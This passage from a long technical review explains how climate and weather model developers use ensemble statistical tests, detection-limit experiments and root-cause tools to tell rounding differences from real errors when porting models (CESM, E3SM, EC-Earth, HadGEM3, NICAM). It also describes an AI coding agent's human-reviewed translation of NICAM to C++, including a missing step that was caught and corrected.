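| CESM, 2018 | 108 | 9 steps | 50 | 2.0 | 350 runs |
| MPAS-A, 2025 | 43 | 12 steps | 26 | 2.0 | 200 runs |
| CESM 2.3, 2025 | 275 | 7 steps | 130 | 2.24 | 1,800 runs |

By these standards, the original ensemble looks small. It had barely more runs than variables, while the 2025 ensembles have four to seven times as many runs as variables. The original ensemble's standard deviations for the later components were probably too low, which would cause extra false alarms. Milroy and colleagues cite a 2016 study that recommended 300 or 453 one-year runs, built with three different compilers, but ESMCI's documentation still recommends 151.

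### How small a change the test can find

Price-Broncucia and colleagues also measured the test's detection limit, the smallest real change that it detects with a stated probability. They varied four settings of MPAS-A by 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% in both directions. With changes of 10%, all 4,060 possible sets of three runs failed the test for every setting. For smaller changes, the result depended on the setting. The test was most sensitive to the height at which the model begins to damp vertical motion, normally 22,000 m. It detected a change of 0.1%, or 22 m, in that height.

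They also tried a realistic programming error. MPAS-A sets a minimum viscosity for the air in the top three layers of the atmosphere. The minimum is a fixed value μ in the top layer, ⅔μ in the second and ⅓μ in the third. They rewrote the three lines of code that set these minimums as a loop that works for any number of layers. They then wrote a faulty version of the loop that counts one layer too far, so the minimums become ⅔μ, ⅓μ and 0.

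A bit-for-bit comparison can't separate the two versions, because even the correct loop changes the rounding. The size of the differences doesn't separate them either, because after six simulated hours the rounding differences had grown enough to hide the error. The typical (root mean square) difference from the original in horizontal wind was then 0.12430 for the correct loop and 0.12436 for the faulty one. The correct loop failed the ensemble test in 0.22% of cases, about the rate expected from chance, and the faulty loop failed it in all cases.

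The test can still miss an error that changes where something happens but not how much of it there is worldwide. Price-Broncucia and colleagues consider such errors very rare in atmosphere models, though an earlier study found that global averages hid changes in an ocean model. The test also can't detect an error in a part of the model that doesn't affect any output variables.

A failure means only that the two versions differ, and the new one may be better. MPAS-A, for example, failed on a newer NCAR computer because the compiler there used FMA, which rounds less often and should in theory be more accurate.

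The developers also wanted to test MPAS-A entirely in single precision and expected it to fail, but the method doesn't work for this yet. At 250 kelvin, adjacent single-precision numbers are about 0.000015 apart, so a change of 10⁻¹⁴ to the starting temperature disappears when the computer rounds it. All the new runs would start from the same state, but the test needs three that differ. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say that how to compare a low-precision model with a high-precision ensemble is an open question.

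## Other statistical tests and the errors they miss

NCAR's ensemble test is one of several ways to decide whether a change to a model matters. E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, has four statistical tests of its own, and other groups have developed more. These tests differ mainly in how long they run the model and which numbers they compare.

| Test | Simulated time | What it compares |
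|---|---|---|
| Perturbation growth (E3SM's atmosphere) | One time step | The state of the air after each parameterization |
| Time-step convergence (E3SM's atmosphere) | 10 minutes | The error caused by longer time steps |
| Grid-cell test (COSMO, a regional weather model) | Hours to three months | Single variables in every grid cell |
| MVK (E3SM's atmosphere) | 14 months | Yearly global averages of 120 variables |
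| MVK-O (E3SM's ocean) | Two years | Yearly averages at every grid point |

### Ten minutes of simulated time

A climate model computes the weather in time steps of, for example, half an hour. Shorter steps take more computing time but should bring the result closer to the exact solution of the model's equations. *A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this convergence to check new versions of a model. According to ACME's *Non-BFB test*, a poster abstract from the project that became E3SM, the results no longer converge to the trusted model's solution if the equations have changed or the compiler has introduced an error.

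Developers first run the trusted model with one-second steps to get a reference solution. They then run both the trusted model and the new version with two-second steps and measure how much each differs from the reference. Suppose the trusted model's temperatures differ from the reference by 0.0010 kelvin (root mean square). Rounding on a new machine hardly changes this difference, so if the new version's temperatures differ by 0.0015 kelvin, it is probably not solving the same equations.

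According to *Climate reproducibility (non-bit-for-bit) testing*, a page of E3SM's documentation, the program measures these distances every ten seconds for several variables, over the whole globe and over land and ocean separately. A change that acts only over land is clearer in the land figures than in the global ones. For each variable, a t test checks whether the new version is farther from the reference than the trusted model is, at a significance level of 0.5%. The new version fails if even one of these tests is significant at any moment.

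In trials with CESM's atmosphere model, Wan and colleagues' test could distinguish rounding differences from the effects of compiler optimizations and parameter changes that alter the climate. The test takes little computing time, but it can't detect errors in diagnostic calculations, which produce output without affecting the rest of the simulation. If the model computes the wind correctly but converts it to the wrong unit when writing it to a file, the new version still passes.

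The perturbation growth test is even shorter. It is related to the 1997 method for checking ports, but it measures differences in the model's atmosphere after each parameterization within a single time step, which can help developers find the part of the code where differences start to grow abnormally.

### A year of simulated time, variable by variable

MVK, short for multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gives a change more time to take effect. *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2026) describes how E3SM's developers use it. Every night, they run the latest code 30 times, simulating 14 months each time, with tiny differences in the starting temperatures. The grid is very coarse, with cells about 7.5 degrees wide. They discard the first two months and average each of 120 variables over the globe and the remaining 12 months.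 This gives 30 values per variable, which they compare with 30 values from a baseline ensemble.

For each variable, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the new and baseline runs. For example, if 20 of the 30 new runs have a global temperature below 287.0 kelvin but only 8 of the 30 baseline runs do, the gap at that temperature is 12/30, or 0.4. With 30 runs on each side, a gap of more than about 0.35 is significant at the 5% level. Unlike the CESM test, this test doesn't require the values to follow a Gaussian distribution.

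With 120 comparisons at the 5% level, an average of six variables will differ by chance. Because the variables are correlated, the developers couldn't use a simple formula to calculate how many to allow. Instead, they drew 500 pairs of 30-run groups from a 150-run ensemble, counted the variables that differed in each pair, and set the limit at 13.

This limit may no longer be right after a major change to the model. Kelleher and Mahajan recomputed it using ensembles that took about 3,700 node hours (a node hour is one computer in the cluster running for an hour). A simple count also gives a variable that barely differs the same weight as one that differs enormously.

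They replaced the count with a method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability that two ensembles from the same model would differ at least this much. The program sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 · i/m.

It treats the variables with the i smallest p-values as different. If there is even one such variable, the new version fails.

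With 120 variables, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0004 to make the new version fail by itself, but the limit for the tenth smallest is about 0.0042. The new version therefore fails if one variable has a p-value of 0.0003 or if ten have p-values of 0.004, but ten p-values of 0.04 are not enough. Under the old count, the new version would have passed in all three cases, provided that no more than 13 variables differed at the 5% level.

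When Kelleher and Mahajan compared groups of runs from the same ensemble, the false alarm rate averaged 4.8% for the count and 3.3% for the new method. On 53 nights when other tests had shown that the code still returned identical bits, the count gave four false alarms and the new method gave one. These numbers are too small to prove much, since a test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would give four or more false alarms in 53 nights about 27% of the time. The new method's main advantage is that developers don't have to recompute a limit for every major version.

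Both methods also caught two real errors. One was a change to chemical reactions in cloud water, which altered how clouds interact with airborne particles and so changed the balance of radiation. The other was a change to the ozone chemistry that raised ozone levels in the lower atmosphere. The developers had expected both changes to alter the exact bits of the output but not the simulated climate. When the changes failed the tests, the developers withdrew and reworked them.

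E3SM's developers have also tried tests that compare all variables jointly, which can catch combinations such as heavy rain without clouds. The energy test, for example, treats each run as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. It checks whether runs from different ensembles are farther apart on average than runs from the same ensemble. But *An ensemble-based statistical methodology to detect differences* (Zeman and Schär, 2022) reports that the joint tests generally needed more runs than the variable-by-variable test to detect a change reliably.

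### Measuring the detection limit

A test's power is the probability that it detects a given change. To measure it, developers make changes of known size and count how often the test detects them. Kelleher and Mahajan did this with `clubb_c1`, a constant that affects how quickly small-scale vertical air motions die out. They ran the model 120 times with each new value. Then, 1,000 times for each value, they drew 30 of these runs and 30 runs of the unchanged model and compared the two sets.

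| Increase in `clubb_c1` | Detected by the count | Detected by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3–4% | 3–4% |
| 5% | Over 80% | Over 90% |
| 10% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The new version of the test fails about as often after a 1% increase as it would by chance, so it effectively can't detect a change this small. The smallest change it can detect 90% of the time is a little under 5%.

This limit applies only to this constant and to ensembles of 30 runs. Both methods detected a 10% increase in the drag that mountains exert on the air only 6 to 8% of the time. The increase had to be about 40% before they detected it more than 90% of the time. More runs would lower these limits, but 30 runs already take about 53 node hours every night.

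The results are less certain to apply to the grids scientists use. Kelleher and Mahajan made one comparison on a grid with cells about one degree wide, again with `clubb_c1` raised by 5%. The new method easily detected the change, counting 22 variables as different, but one comparison isn't enough to measure its power.

### Why the ocean needs longer runs

The ocean responds slowly, so a short run may end before an error has had much effect. CESM's developers used to check ports of their ocean model by measuring how quickly differences grew over the first five days. Mahajan notes in *Ensuring Statistical Reproducibility of Ocean Model Simulations* that this check missed changes to the model's equation solver that altered the simulated climate.

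His own test uses two-year runs of MPAS-O, E3SM's ocean model, and compares averages over the second year. Tiny differences between runs grew quickly in the first few days, but their growth leveled off only after about a year. The ocean's average temperature was still drifting after about 90 simulated years, and a shared drift can make two ensembles look more alike than they are. He therefore started the runs at year 50, when the temperature was roughly steady for about a decade.

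Global averages are also less suitable for the ocean because conditions vary so much from place to place. Mahajan therefore applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at each grid point and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for the number of points. An ocean test that NCAR introduced in 2016 also works point by point, comparing one new run with about 40 trusted ones. At least 90% of the points must pass.

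To measure his test's power, Mahajan changed κ, a setting that controls how strongly the model mimics ocean eddies too small for its grid. κ is normally 1,800 m²/s. With 30 runs in each ensemble, the test detected a reduction to 1,799.95 in about 40% of comparisons, to 1,799.5 in about 90%, and to 1,799 in all of them. With 60 runs in each, it detected the reduction to 1,799.5 nearly every time.

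A change of less than 0.06% is therefore enough to fail the test, compared with about 5% for `clubb_c1` in the atmosphere. The two settings are too different to compare directly, but the ocean test probably detects such a small change partly because the simulated ocean has little internal variability. Its grid points are about 240 km apart, and the same year of weather drives it repeatedly, which rules out El Niño. Mahajan concedes that the difference between 1,800 and 1,799 may not matter scientifically and that the test may be too strict.

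### Testing every grid cell of a weather model

Zeman and Schär also test each grid cell separately, but they look for differences in the first hours and days of the simulation. Their model, COSMO, simulates the weather over Europe. At regular intervals, they compare each variable in the old and new versions cell by cell and compute the share of cells that differ significantly.

The share of differing cells is hard to interpret because neighbouring cells have similar weather, so chance differences cluster. If 10,000 cells were independent, 537 or more would differ by chance in only about 5% of comparisons. In real weather maps, this can happen much more often. Zeman and Schär therefore also compare runs of the old version with each other and set a limit at the share of differing cells that only 5% of these comparisons exceed. The new version fails for a variable if its average share reaches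 this limit.

The method was tested with extra horizontal diffusion, the kind of smoothing that the 2015 CESM test had missed, equal to only 0.5% of the model's default amount. With 100 runs per ensemble, the method detected the change in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface for the first 60 hours. After that, the model's internal variability hid it. The method detected less of the added diffusion when the output was first averaged over blocks of up to 16 × 16 cells, which is direct evidence that averaging over an area can hide small-scale changes.

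The best time to look for a change depends on which part of the model it affects. When Zeman and Schär slightly lowered the minimum amount of vertical heat mixing, the effect on air temperature near the ground was usually undetectable after 25 days. Nearly three metres down in the soil, the runs had not yet diverged in the first few days, so there was almost nothing to compare. The effect was weaker in the deeper soil layers but remained detectable for longer. Switching off the drag from small-scale mountains, a much larger change, had an effect that was detectable almost continuously for all 90 days.

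Unlike the 2025 version of the CESM test, the method also works with single precision. Zeman and Schär start their runs with relative changes of up to 10⁻⁴, which are large enough to remain after rounding to single precision. After a few hours, the runs differ about as much as they would have with initial changes of 10⁻¹⁶. The test detected the switch from double to single precision about as often as it detected the extra diffusion. Yet the Swiss weather service uses the single-precision version for its forecasts, after a careful evaluation suggested only very small differences.

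Extremes are harder to test than averages because each run contains only a few of them. Kelleher and Mahajan cite earlier work with ensembles of about 60 runs, in which extremes of temperature and precipitation were often indistinguishable even though the averages clearly differed. A test of extremes can therefore miss a change that a test of averages would detect.

### Letting a classifier look for differences

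All of these tests require someone to decide in advance which numbers to compare. In *HECT*, Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020) propose leaving more of this choice to a classifier, a machine-learning program that sorts items into categories. They would train it to distinguish runs of the new version from trusted runs. If it does better than chance, the two versions differ.

For each run Xᵢ, the classifier estimates the probability r(Xᵢ) that it came from the new version. If π is the true share of new runs among all N runs, the test statistic is

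T = (1/N) · Σ (r(Xᵢ) − π)².

With 50 runs of each version, π is 0.5. If the classifier can't distinguish the two versions, it returns 0.5 for every run, and T is 0. If it identifies every run with certainty, it returns 0 or 1, and T is 0.25. Repeating the calculation with ensembles that contain only trusted runs shows how large T can get by chance.

A neural network could use complete weather maps, or the whole sequence of time steps, to find local changes that a global average hides and to show where the versions differ. But a single nine-step run of CESM's atmosphere contains about 1.7 billion numbers, and there are usually fewer than five test runs. With so few runs, a classifier could easily learn their accidental features. Dalmasso and colleagues suggest starting with a network trained on other data and using some averaging if necessary. They describe planned experiments but no results,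 so it is unknown how small a change the method can detect.

### What it means to pass

A statistical test can miss real changes below its detection limit, so E3SM's documentation goes too far in stating that a new version that passes produces either the same bits or a "statistically identical climate". Kelleher and Mahajan interpret a pass more cautiously. With 30 runs, it suggests that the change probably has a smaller effect than raising `clubb_c1` by 5%. Without a measured detection limit, a pass is weak evidence, because almost any change will pass if the ensemble is small enough.

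Small errors can also add up. E3SM's developers keep the same baseline until they approve a change that is meant to alter the climate. If they made five changes, each equivalent to raising `clubb_c1` by 1%, the first few would probably pass, but the combined error could eventually fail the test. The developers might then blame the latest change, although it was no worse than the others. If they created a new baseline before the test failed, it would include the accumulated error.

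Even a year-long test does not fully represent a model's long-term climate. ACME's *Exploring an Ensemble-Based Approach to Atmospheric Climate Modeling and Testing at Scale* compared many short runs with one long simulation of the same atmosphere model and found that their global yearly averages had statistically different distributions. Mahajan points out that tests lasting only a few steps also don't exercise the full code. A statistical test of any length can't find an error in an option that its runs never switch on.

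These tests also can't judge a change that is supposed to alter the results. In *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), Altuntas, Baker and colleagues consider them suitable for changes such as a compiler upgrade or a port, which shouldn't affect the scientific conclusions. If developers add a physical process, the new version should fail whether or not they programmed it correctly. Experts then have to judge the results, as they did before NCAR had its ensemble test.

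Altuntas and colleagues recommend also checking whether the code has properties that any correct version must have. Their example is a formula for mixing in the upper ocean, whose mixing coefficient K must always be positive. They wrote a simplified version of the formula for CIVL, a program that works with symbols instead of particular numbers, so it can cover many inputs at once. In less than a second, CIVL found a case in which K was not positive, a defect that earlier work had reported. It found no such case in the corrected formula over three iterations of the main loop.

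This check needs neither a trusted old version nor an ensemble, so it can be used on code that is meant to give new answers. But it tests only the properties that someone has specified. For example, a formula can keep K positive and still make the simulated ocean mix far too strongly.

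## Climate models moved to new machines

When a port fails a statistical test, the developers know only that its results differ from the reference configuration's. The new machine or compiler may have an error, or the model may contain a mistake that earlier machines never exposed. Part of the code may be so sensitive that harmless rounding differences produce a different simulated climate. The test may also be too strict. The table lists the main cases and the best explanation for each.

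| Model and change | Best explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CESM on Mira, before 2015 | Error in CESM's own code | Found |
| CESM with the Intel 15 compiler and `-O3` | Compiler error | Suspected, never diagnosed |
| CESM on Mira, 2015 | Cloud code that is sensitive to fused multiply-add (FMA) | Trigger found, deeper cause open |
| CESM on Blue Waters and Eos, 2015 | Borderline results | Unexplained |
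| EC-Earth 3.1 on two machines | Treatment of river water around Antarctica | Likely |
| HadGEM3 on two machines | Averages over too few years | Well supported |
| NICAM rewritten for GPUs | Step missing from the new code | Found and corrected |

### CESM on eight machines

In 2015, Baker and colleagues ran the ensemble test on eight machines other than Yellowstone, NCAR's reference machine. They tested one, Goldbach, with two compilers. A port fails if three or more principal components are out of range. CESM officially supported all these machines, so the developers expected every port to pass.

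| Machine | Hardware | Compiler | Components out of range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Cray XE6 | PGI | 1 | Pass |
| Blue Waters | Cray XE6 | PGI | 5 | Fail |
| Edison | Cray XC30 | Intel | 1 | Pass |
| Eos | Cray XC30 | Intel | 4 | Fail |
| Mira | IBM Blue Gene/Q | IBM | 5 | Fail |
| Titan | AMD Opteron | PGI | 0 | Pass |
| Janus | Intel Westmere | Intel | 1 | Pass |
| Goldbach | Intel Xeon | Intel | 0 | Pass |
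| Goldbach | Intel Xeon | PGI | 0 | Pass |

The three failures were close to the limit, whereas the deliberate changes to the climate that failed the same test had put between 9 and 45 components out of range. Still, chance alone is a poor explanation, because with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, three or more of nine correct ports would fail only about one time in 100,000.

The type of hardware doesn't explain the failures either. Blue Waters failed and Hopper passed, although both were Cray XE6 machines with a PGI compiler. Eos and Edison were also the same type of machine, with compilers from the same company.

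Baker and colleagues checked whether their ensemble from a single compiler varied too little. They ran seven more sets of three simulations on Mira and seven more on Blue Waters, for a total of eight sets per machine. They also made three new ensembles on Yellowstone, two with other compilers and one without optimization, and compared every set with all four ensembles. The number of components out of range depended on the ensemble, but some sets passed and others failed with every ensemble.

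At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a correct port should have a 96% chance of passing all eight sets, while a port with a serious error should fail nearly all of them. Mira and Blue Waters had mixed results, so they probably differed from Yellowstone by a small but real amount, near the test's detection limit. Changing the compiler used for the ensemble didn't remove the difference. Baker and colleagues concluded that these were borderline cases, in which it is hard to tell a bug from the model's internal variability.

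A follow-up study, *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations* (2016), found that the test classifies ports more accurately if the ensemble combines runs from several compilers, according to Milroy and colleagues. It also found the cause of the failure on Mira.

Blue Waters and Eos received less attention. *Keeping Science on Keel When Software Moves* (Ahn, Baker and colleagues, 2021) doesn't mention them and reports that only one of the many supported machines failed, whereas the 2015 results show three failures. Blue Waters and Eos may have passed once the ensemble was broader.

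### Two failures that were not close

Earlier, while NCAR was still developing the test, a trial version of CESM had failed decisively on Mira but passed on every other machine. An extensive investigation found that the simulated atmosphere's energy balance was wrong, and eventually traced the error to the code that uses random numbers to represent clouds, rather than to the machine.

The error was in CESM, but it appeared only on big-endian machines, and Mira was the only one in the group. Computers store a number as several bytes. Big-endian machines put the most significant byte first, and little-endian machines put it last. Code that handles a number as a whole works the same way on both, but code that handles its bytes separately may not. Baker and colleagues write that this early success in finding the error encouraged them to continue developing the test.

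The other large failure involved a compiler and occurred on Yellowstone at `-O3`, an optimization level more aggressive than the usual `-O2`. One component was out of range with versions 13 and 14 of the Intel compiler, but 38 were out of range with version 15. Version 15 had passed at `-O2`, again with one component out of range, so the failure required both the new version and the stronger optimization.

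Baker and colleagues took this as a sign of a problem with the compiler. Finding it in one and a half million lines of code would have taken a long time, so they chose not to use that compiler. Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The mistake could instead have been in CESM, because a program that relies on something the Fortran standard doesn't guarantee can work for years and then fail when a new compiler optimizes it differently.

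### The failures caused by fused multiply-add

*Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes the investigation of Mira's 2015 failure, which took several months and the expertise of many scientists and engineers. The team first measured how much each output variable contributed to the failure rate. They traced the most affected variables to the Morrison–Gettelman microphysics, a module that calculates how cloud droplets and ice crystals form and grow. They then used a tool called KGen to extract this module from CESM and run it by itself. Several of its variables had substantially different values on Mira and Yellowstone, and the team attributed the differences to Mira's FMA instructions.

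`nctend`, the rate of change in the number of cloud droplets, also differed between Yellowstone and newer Intel processors that have FMA, which suggests that the problem was not peculiar to IBM's processor. Milroy and colleagues later reported that CESM failed both the one-year and the nine-step tests on two more supercomputers, Summit and Cheyenne, with FMA enabled.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that Milroy and colleagues ran entirely on Cheyenne, so a difference in hardware can't explain the result. They switched off AVX2, a group of processor instructions that includes FMA, to make the reference ensemble. New runs failed 2% of the tests with AVX2 off and 92% with it on. AVX2 includes other instructions too, but given the findings on Mira, FMA is very likely responsible.

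It is harder to say what is wrong, because FMA rounds less often and it would be odd to call that an error. Ahn and colleagues suspect that part of CESM's code is unstable or too sensitive, and say that developers should ideally redesign it so that the results are consistent with or without FMA.

*The Fused Multiply-Add and Global Atmospheric Models* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and Duda, 2024) examines why ports fail with fused multiply-add (FMA) when changes of compiler, optimization level, processor type and processor count pass as expected. It studies how FMA changes the distribution of the models' output. MPAS-A, a different atmosphere model, had also failed with FMA, so a weakness in one CESM module is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

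One possibility is that FMA disturbs exact cancellations, as in the three-digit example from the first section. Suppose a cloud formula subtracts the water that rains out from the water available, then checks whether any is left. If the two amounts are equal, separate instructions give 0, but FMA may leave a tiny positive or negative remainder, and the program may take a different branch. A new compiler that only reorders long sums would not change the result of such a short expression. This would fit the pattern of failures, but it is a guess.

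### Finding the line responsible

A failed ensemble test doesn't show where in the code the problem lies. For smaller programs, Ahn and colleagues offer a tool called FLiT, which searches for the responsible file by elimination. It compiles every source file twice, once with trusted settings and once with the suspect ones, and then builds programs that mix the two versions.

Suppose a program has eight files, and optimizing the third changes the result. FLiT might first optimize only files 1 to 4, which gives the wrong result. It then tries files 1 and 2, which give the right result, and file 3 alone, which gives the wrong one. Finally, it optimizes every file except file 3, and if the result is right, the search is complete. Each run before this check halves the number of files that could be responsible, so finding one responsible file among 97 takes about seven runs plus the check. FLiT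 can then search the functions within that file the same way.

The method assumes that each responsible file changes the result by itself, and FLiT checks this assumption. The program must also give the same result every time it runs with the same settings.

In one test of MFEM, a library for solving equations on a grid, optimizations that included AVX2 and FMA changed the result by 193%. FLiT traced this to one short function that multiplies a matrix by its transpose and adds the product to another matrix. MFEM's developers hadn't known about the problem. As with CESM's cloud code, the optimizations may only have exposed a calculation that was already unstable.

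CESM is too large and chaotic for this approach alone. Milroy and colleagues therefore treat its source code as a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the program uses the first to compute the second. Take two lines of code:

`cloud = vapor + ice`

`rain = cloud * rate`

These produce arrows from `vapor` and `ice` to `cloud`, and from `cloud` and `rate` to `rain`. If `rain` is wrong, following the arrows backwards from it leads to every variable that could have caused the error.

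The team first removed code that the chosen configuration doesn't include and routines that hadn't run by the second time step. This reduced about 1.5 million lines to 660,000, which became a graph of about 100,000 variables and 170,000 arrows. The search then has four steps:

1. A statistical method picks the output variables, usually about five, that best distinguish the failing runs from the ensemble.
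2. The program follows the arrows backwards from these variables and keeps only the variables it reaches. In the FMA case, 4,159 remained.
3. It divides this smaller graph into clusters, called communities, by repeatedly removing the connection that the largest number of shortest paths pass through. Connections between clusters tend to go first.
4. It ranks the variables in each cluster and selects the top ten or so for comparison between a good run and a failing one.

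The ranking uses eigenvector centrality, which gives variable i the score

cᵢ = (1/λ) · Σ cⱼ, where the sum covers every variable j with an arrow to i.

λ is a scaling constant. A variable scores high if many high-scoring variables feed into it, so an error somewhere upstream is likely to reach it. If the selected variables differ between the two runs, the search continues only among the variables that feed into them. If they agree, it discards those variables and continues with the rest.

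Without the clusters, variables from the busiest part of the model would dominate the ranking. One trial replaced CESM's random number generator, which affected a smaller cluster. The ten highest-ranked variables in that cluster did not depend on the generator, so they would have shown no difference. Discarding everything that fed into them left a much smaller graph, and the next variables selected from it would have shown the change.

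For FMA, the team already had a list of 42 affected variables from the microphysics module. Only five of these were among the 4,159, but four of the five ranked in the top 15 of their cluster. One was `nctend`, which the manual investigation had also found. Ahn and colleagues report that the graph method took less than an hour on a single processor to reach the same conclusion as that investigation.

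The comparison with months of manual work overstates the method's advantage. The team only simulated the last step, using the known location of each change to work out whether the selected variables would differ instead of reading their values from a running model. In one trial, where a typing error had changed a coefficient in a formula for water vapor from 0.0081328 to 0.0081828, so many variables depended on one another that further rounds could no longer shrink the graph.

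Milroy and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment with real simulations. They merged each module's variables into one point, ranked the 561 modules, and switched off AVX2 in 50 of them.

| Modules with AVX2 off | Share of tests that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 50 largest | 86% |
| 50 chosen at random (average of ten samples) | 83% |
| 50 most central | 8% |
| All | 2% |

The ranking identified the modules through which FMA affects the results. As a compromise, developers could switch FMA off in fewer than a tenth of the modules and keep its speed in the others.

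### EC-Earth and the water around Antarctica

The CESM ports mainly involved the atmosphere over a year or less. Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues tested a model that also includes the slower-changing ocean and sea ice in *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model* (2020). They ran two versions of EC-Earth, each on two computing systems. Both versions have an atmospheric grid spacing of about 80 km.

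The researchers first checked that each version of the model was deterministic, using settings that forced the parallel program to run under the same conditions each time, so differences between the machines were unlikely to be ordinary run-to-run variation. Version 3.1 then gave statistically different climates on the two machines, but the newer version 3.2 did not.

Massonnet and colleagues think the likely cause was how version 3.1 treated river water entering the sea along the Antarctic coast. If so, the change of machine revealed a weakness in the model. But version 3.2 also had a newer ocean model, 75 ocean levels instead of 46, a different coupler and five categories of sea-ice thickness instead of one, so its success doesn't show which change solved the problem. Settling that would require changing only the treatment of river water in version 3.1 and repeating the comparison.

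The EC-Earth consortium of 27 institutions adopted the procedure as its standard test for new versions and machines. Massonnet and colleagues recommend assuming that a climate model's results depend on the computing system until a test shows otherwise. Their advice is more cautious than NCAR's expectation that all supported machines would pass, and the three failures in 2015 suggest the caution is justified.

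### HadGEM3 and the length of a fair comparison

British researchers often run an experiment on one machine and compare it with a reference simulation the Met Office ran on another. In *Machine dependence and reproducibility for coupled climate simulations* (2020), Guarino, Sime and colleagues examined whether such comparisons are valid. They used HadGEM3-GC3.1, a model of the atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice, with greenhouse gases and other outside influences fixed at their 1850 levels.

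The Met Office simulated 700 years to let the model settle, then another 500 years as the reference. Guarino and colleagues started from the end of the 700 years and simulated 200 years on ARCHER, a research supercomputer. The two runs used the same optimization settings but different processors, compiler versions and core counts (2,500 and 1,500).

An earlier test of the port, which compared 50 perturbed runs on each machine, had found no significant problem, but each run covered only 24 hours. The long simulations looked more worrying. In some ten-year averages, global air temperature differed by 0.2 °C, Southern Hemisphere sea ice area by 1.2 million km², and heat radiated to space by 1 watt per square meter.

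Guarino and colleagues tested whether the port had changed the model or the two runs had merely simulated different weather. They divided the average difference between the runs by the standard deviation of the reference run. A ratio above 1 means the difference is larger than the estimated internal variability. The ratio was well above 1 in some places for shorter averages, including those over 100 years, but it was below 1 everywhere over the full 200 years.

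Guarino and colleagues attribute the differences that remain after 100 years to El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather far away. Large differences in sea surface temperature and sea ice appeared in the regions that El Niño influences. A century may contain too few of these events for two runs to have the same average, even if the underlying climate is identical. The protocols for many internationally coordinated climate experiments recommend runs of at least 100 years, but Guarino and colleagues recommend 200 where possible.

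Their explanation is convincing mainly because the differences shrank toward zero as the averaging period grew. If the port had changed the climate, part of the difference should have remained. The limit of 1 is much weaker evidence. If each average covered 200 independent years, chance would typically make the two differ by only about a tenth of the yearly standard deviation. A real shift of half a standard deviation would be clearly larger than that, yet it would still count as internal variability. Real years are not fully independent, which makes chance differences larger, but probably not as large as the limit allows.

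A French climate model also needed long comparisons. Massonnet and colleagues cite a 2013 study which found that a run of the model had to cover at least about 70 years before its surface pressure and precipitation could be expected to stay within the range of the reference.

### NICAM, translated by an AI agent

*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, October 2026) describes moving NICAM, a Japanese atmosphere model written in Fortran, to a new programming language as well as a new machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, translated the parts needed for one production configuration into C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same code run on GPUs from different makers. About 140,000 lines of Fortran became 35,000 lines of C++. The agent wrote all the model code, while people approved the plans and reviewed the results.

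The translation had to pass three kinds of checks. Each routine received inputs saved from the Fortran version and had to return the same outputs to within a relative error of 10⁻¹³ or an absolute error of 10⁻¹². There were documented exceptions for intermediate quantities that were unusually sensitive to rounding. The team also compared short runs of 30 or 60 time steps with the original after each stage, and tested the finished model with an ensemble.

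Every routine had passed its tests, but the short runs showed that the heat radiation reaching the ground was consistently off. In the tests, the radiation code had received the surface temperature from the saved Fortran data. In a full run, the model had to reconstruct this temperature at the start, and the agent had left out that step. FESOM2's translators had run into a similar problem, with routines that worked individually but didn't fit together.

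For the ensemble test, Ren and colleagues ran each version 100 times for ten simulated days, changing the starting temperatures by up to 10⁻¹⁰ kelvin. They summarized days 5 to 10 of each run in 59 quantities, such as energy and water budgets and global averages, and measured how many standard deviations each value lay from the Fortran average. For each version, 95.3% of the 5,900 values were within two standard deviations, and the median run had two quantities outside that range.

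An error in a single quantity could leave these totals almost unchanged. If a mistake shifted one of the 59 quantities by a full standard deviation, the overall share would fall only from 95.3% to about 95.1%. With 100 runs of each version, a direct comparison of that quantity would show a difference of about seven standard errors. The distributions for each quantity are therefore better evidence than the totals, and they overlap substantially.

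Ren and colleagues didn't use CESM's pass-or-fail rule or report trials with deliberate errors, so the smallest error their checks could detect is unknown. They claim only that the results are consistent for these quantities over ten days. They also acknowledge that the routine tests used a limited set of inputs and didn't systematically cover extreme cases.

The port was quick and cheap for a project of its kind. The recorded work took 23 active days and 797 human instructions, and the AI use would have cost about $5,600 at list prices. On the same type of NVIDIA chip, the new version ran 1.71 times as fast as the old one. Human review was one of the main limits on progress, because the agent could write code faster than people could check it. As translation gets cheaper, more of the effort in a port will probably go into deciding whether to trust the result.

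### Telling the causes apart

Repeating or extending a comparison shows whether a mismatch is likely to be chance. Changing one thing at a time can then show what triggers it. Neither necessarily shows what needs to change. For example, switching FMA on and off on Cheyenne identified the trigger, but it didn't show whether to change the processor, the cloud code or the test.

Developers need a standard that doesn't depend on either machine, such as a physical law, to decide which of two results is wrong. The wrong energy balance on Mira was evidence of a real error. Ahn and colleagues mention a similar case in Laghos, a program that simulates fluids. When compiled with IBM's compiler at `-O3`, Laghos failed to conserve energy and produced negative densities after a single iteration. Negative densities are physically impossible, so developers can recognize the error without a reference run.

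Where no such standard is available, NCAR treats its trusted machine as correct. This convention is sensible for people who want the same answer, and they can often get it by dropping a compiler or switching off an instruction, without deciding which machine is wrong. But the choice of reference affects which machine looks faulty. If Mira had been the reference when the cloud code contained its big-endian error, all the machines with correct results would have failed the comparison.

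## Results from volunteers' computers

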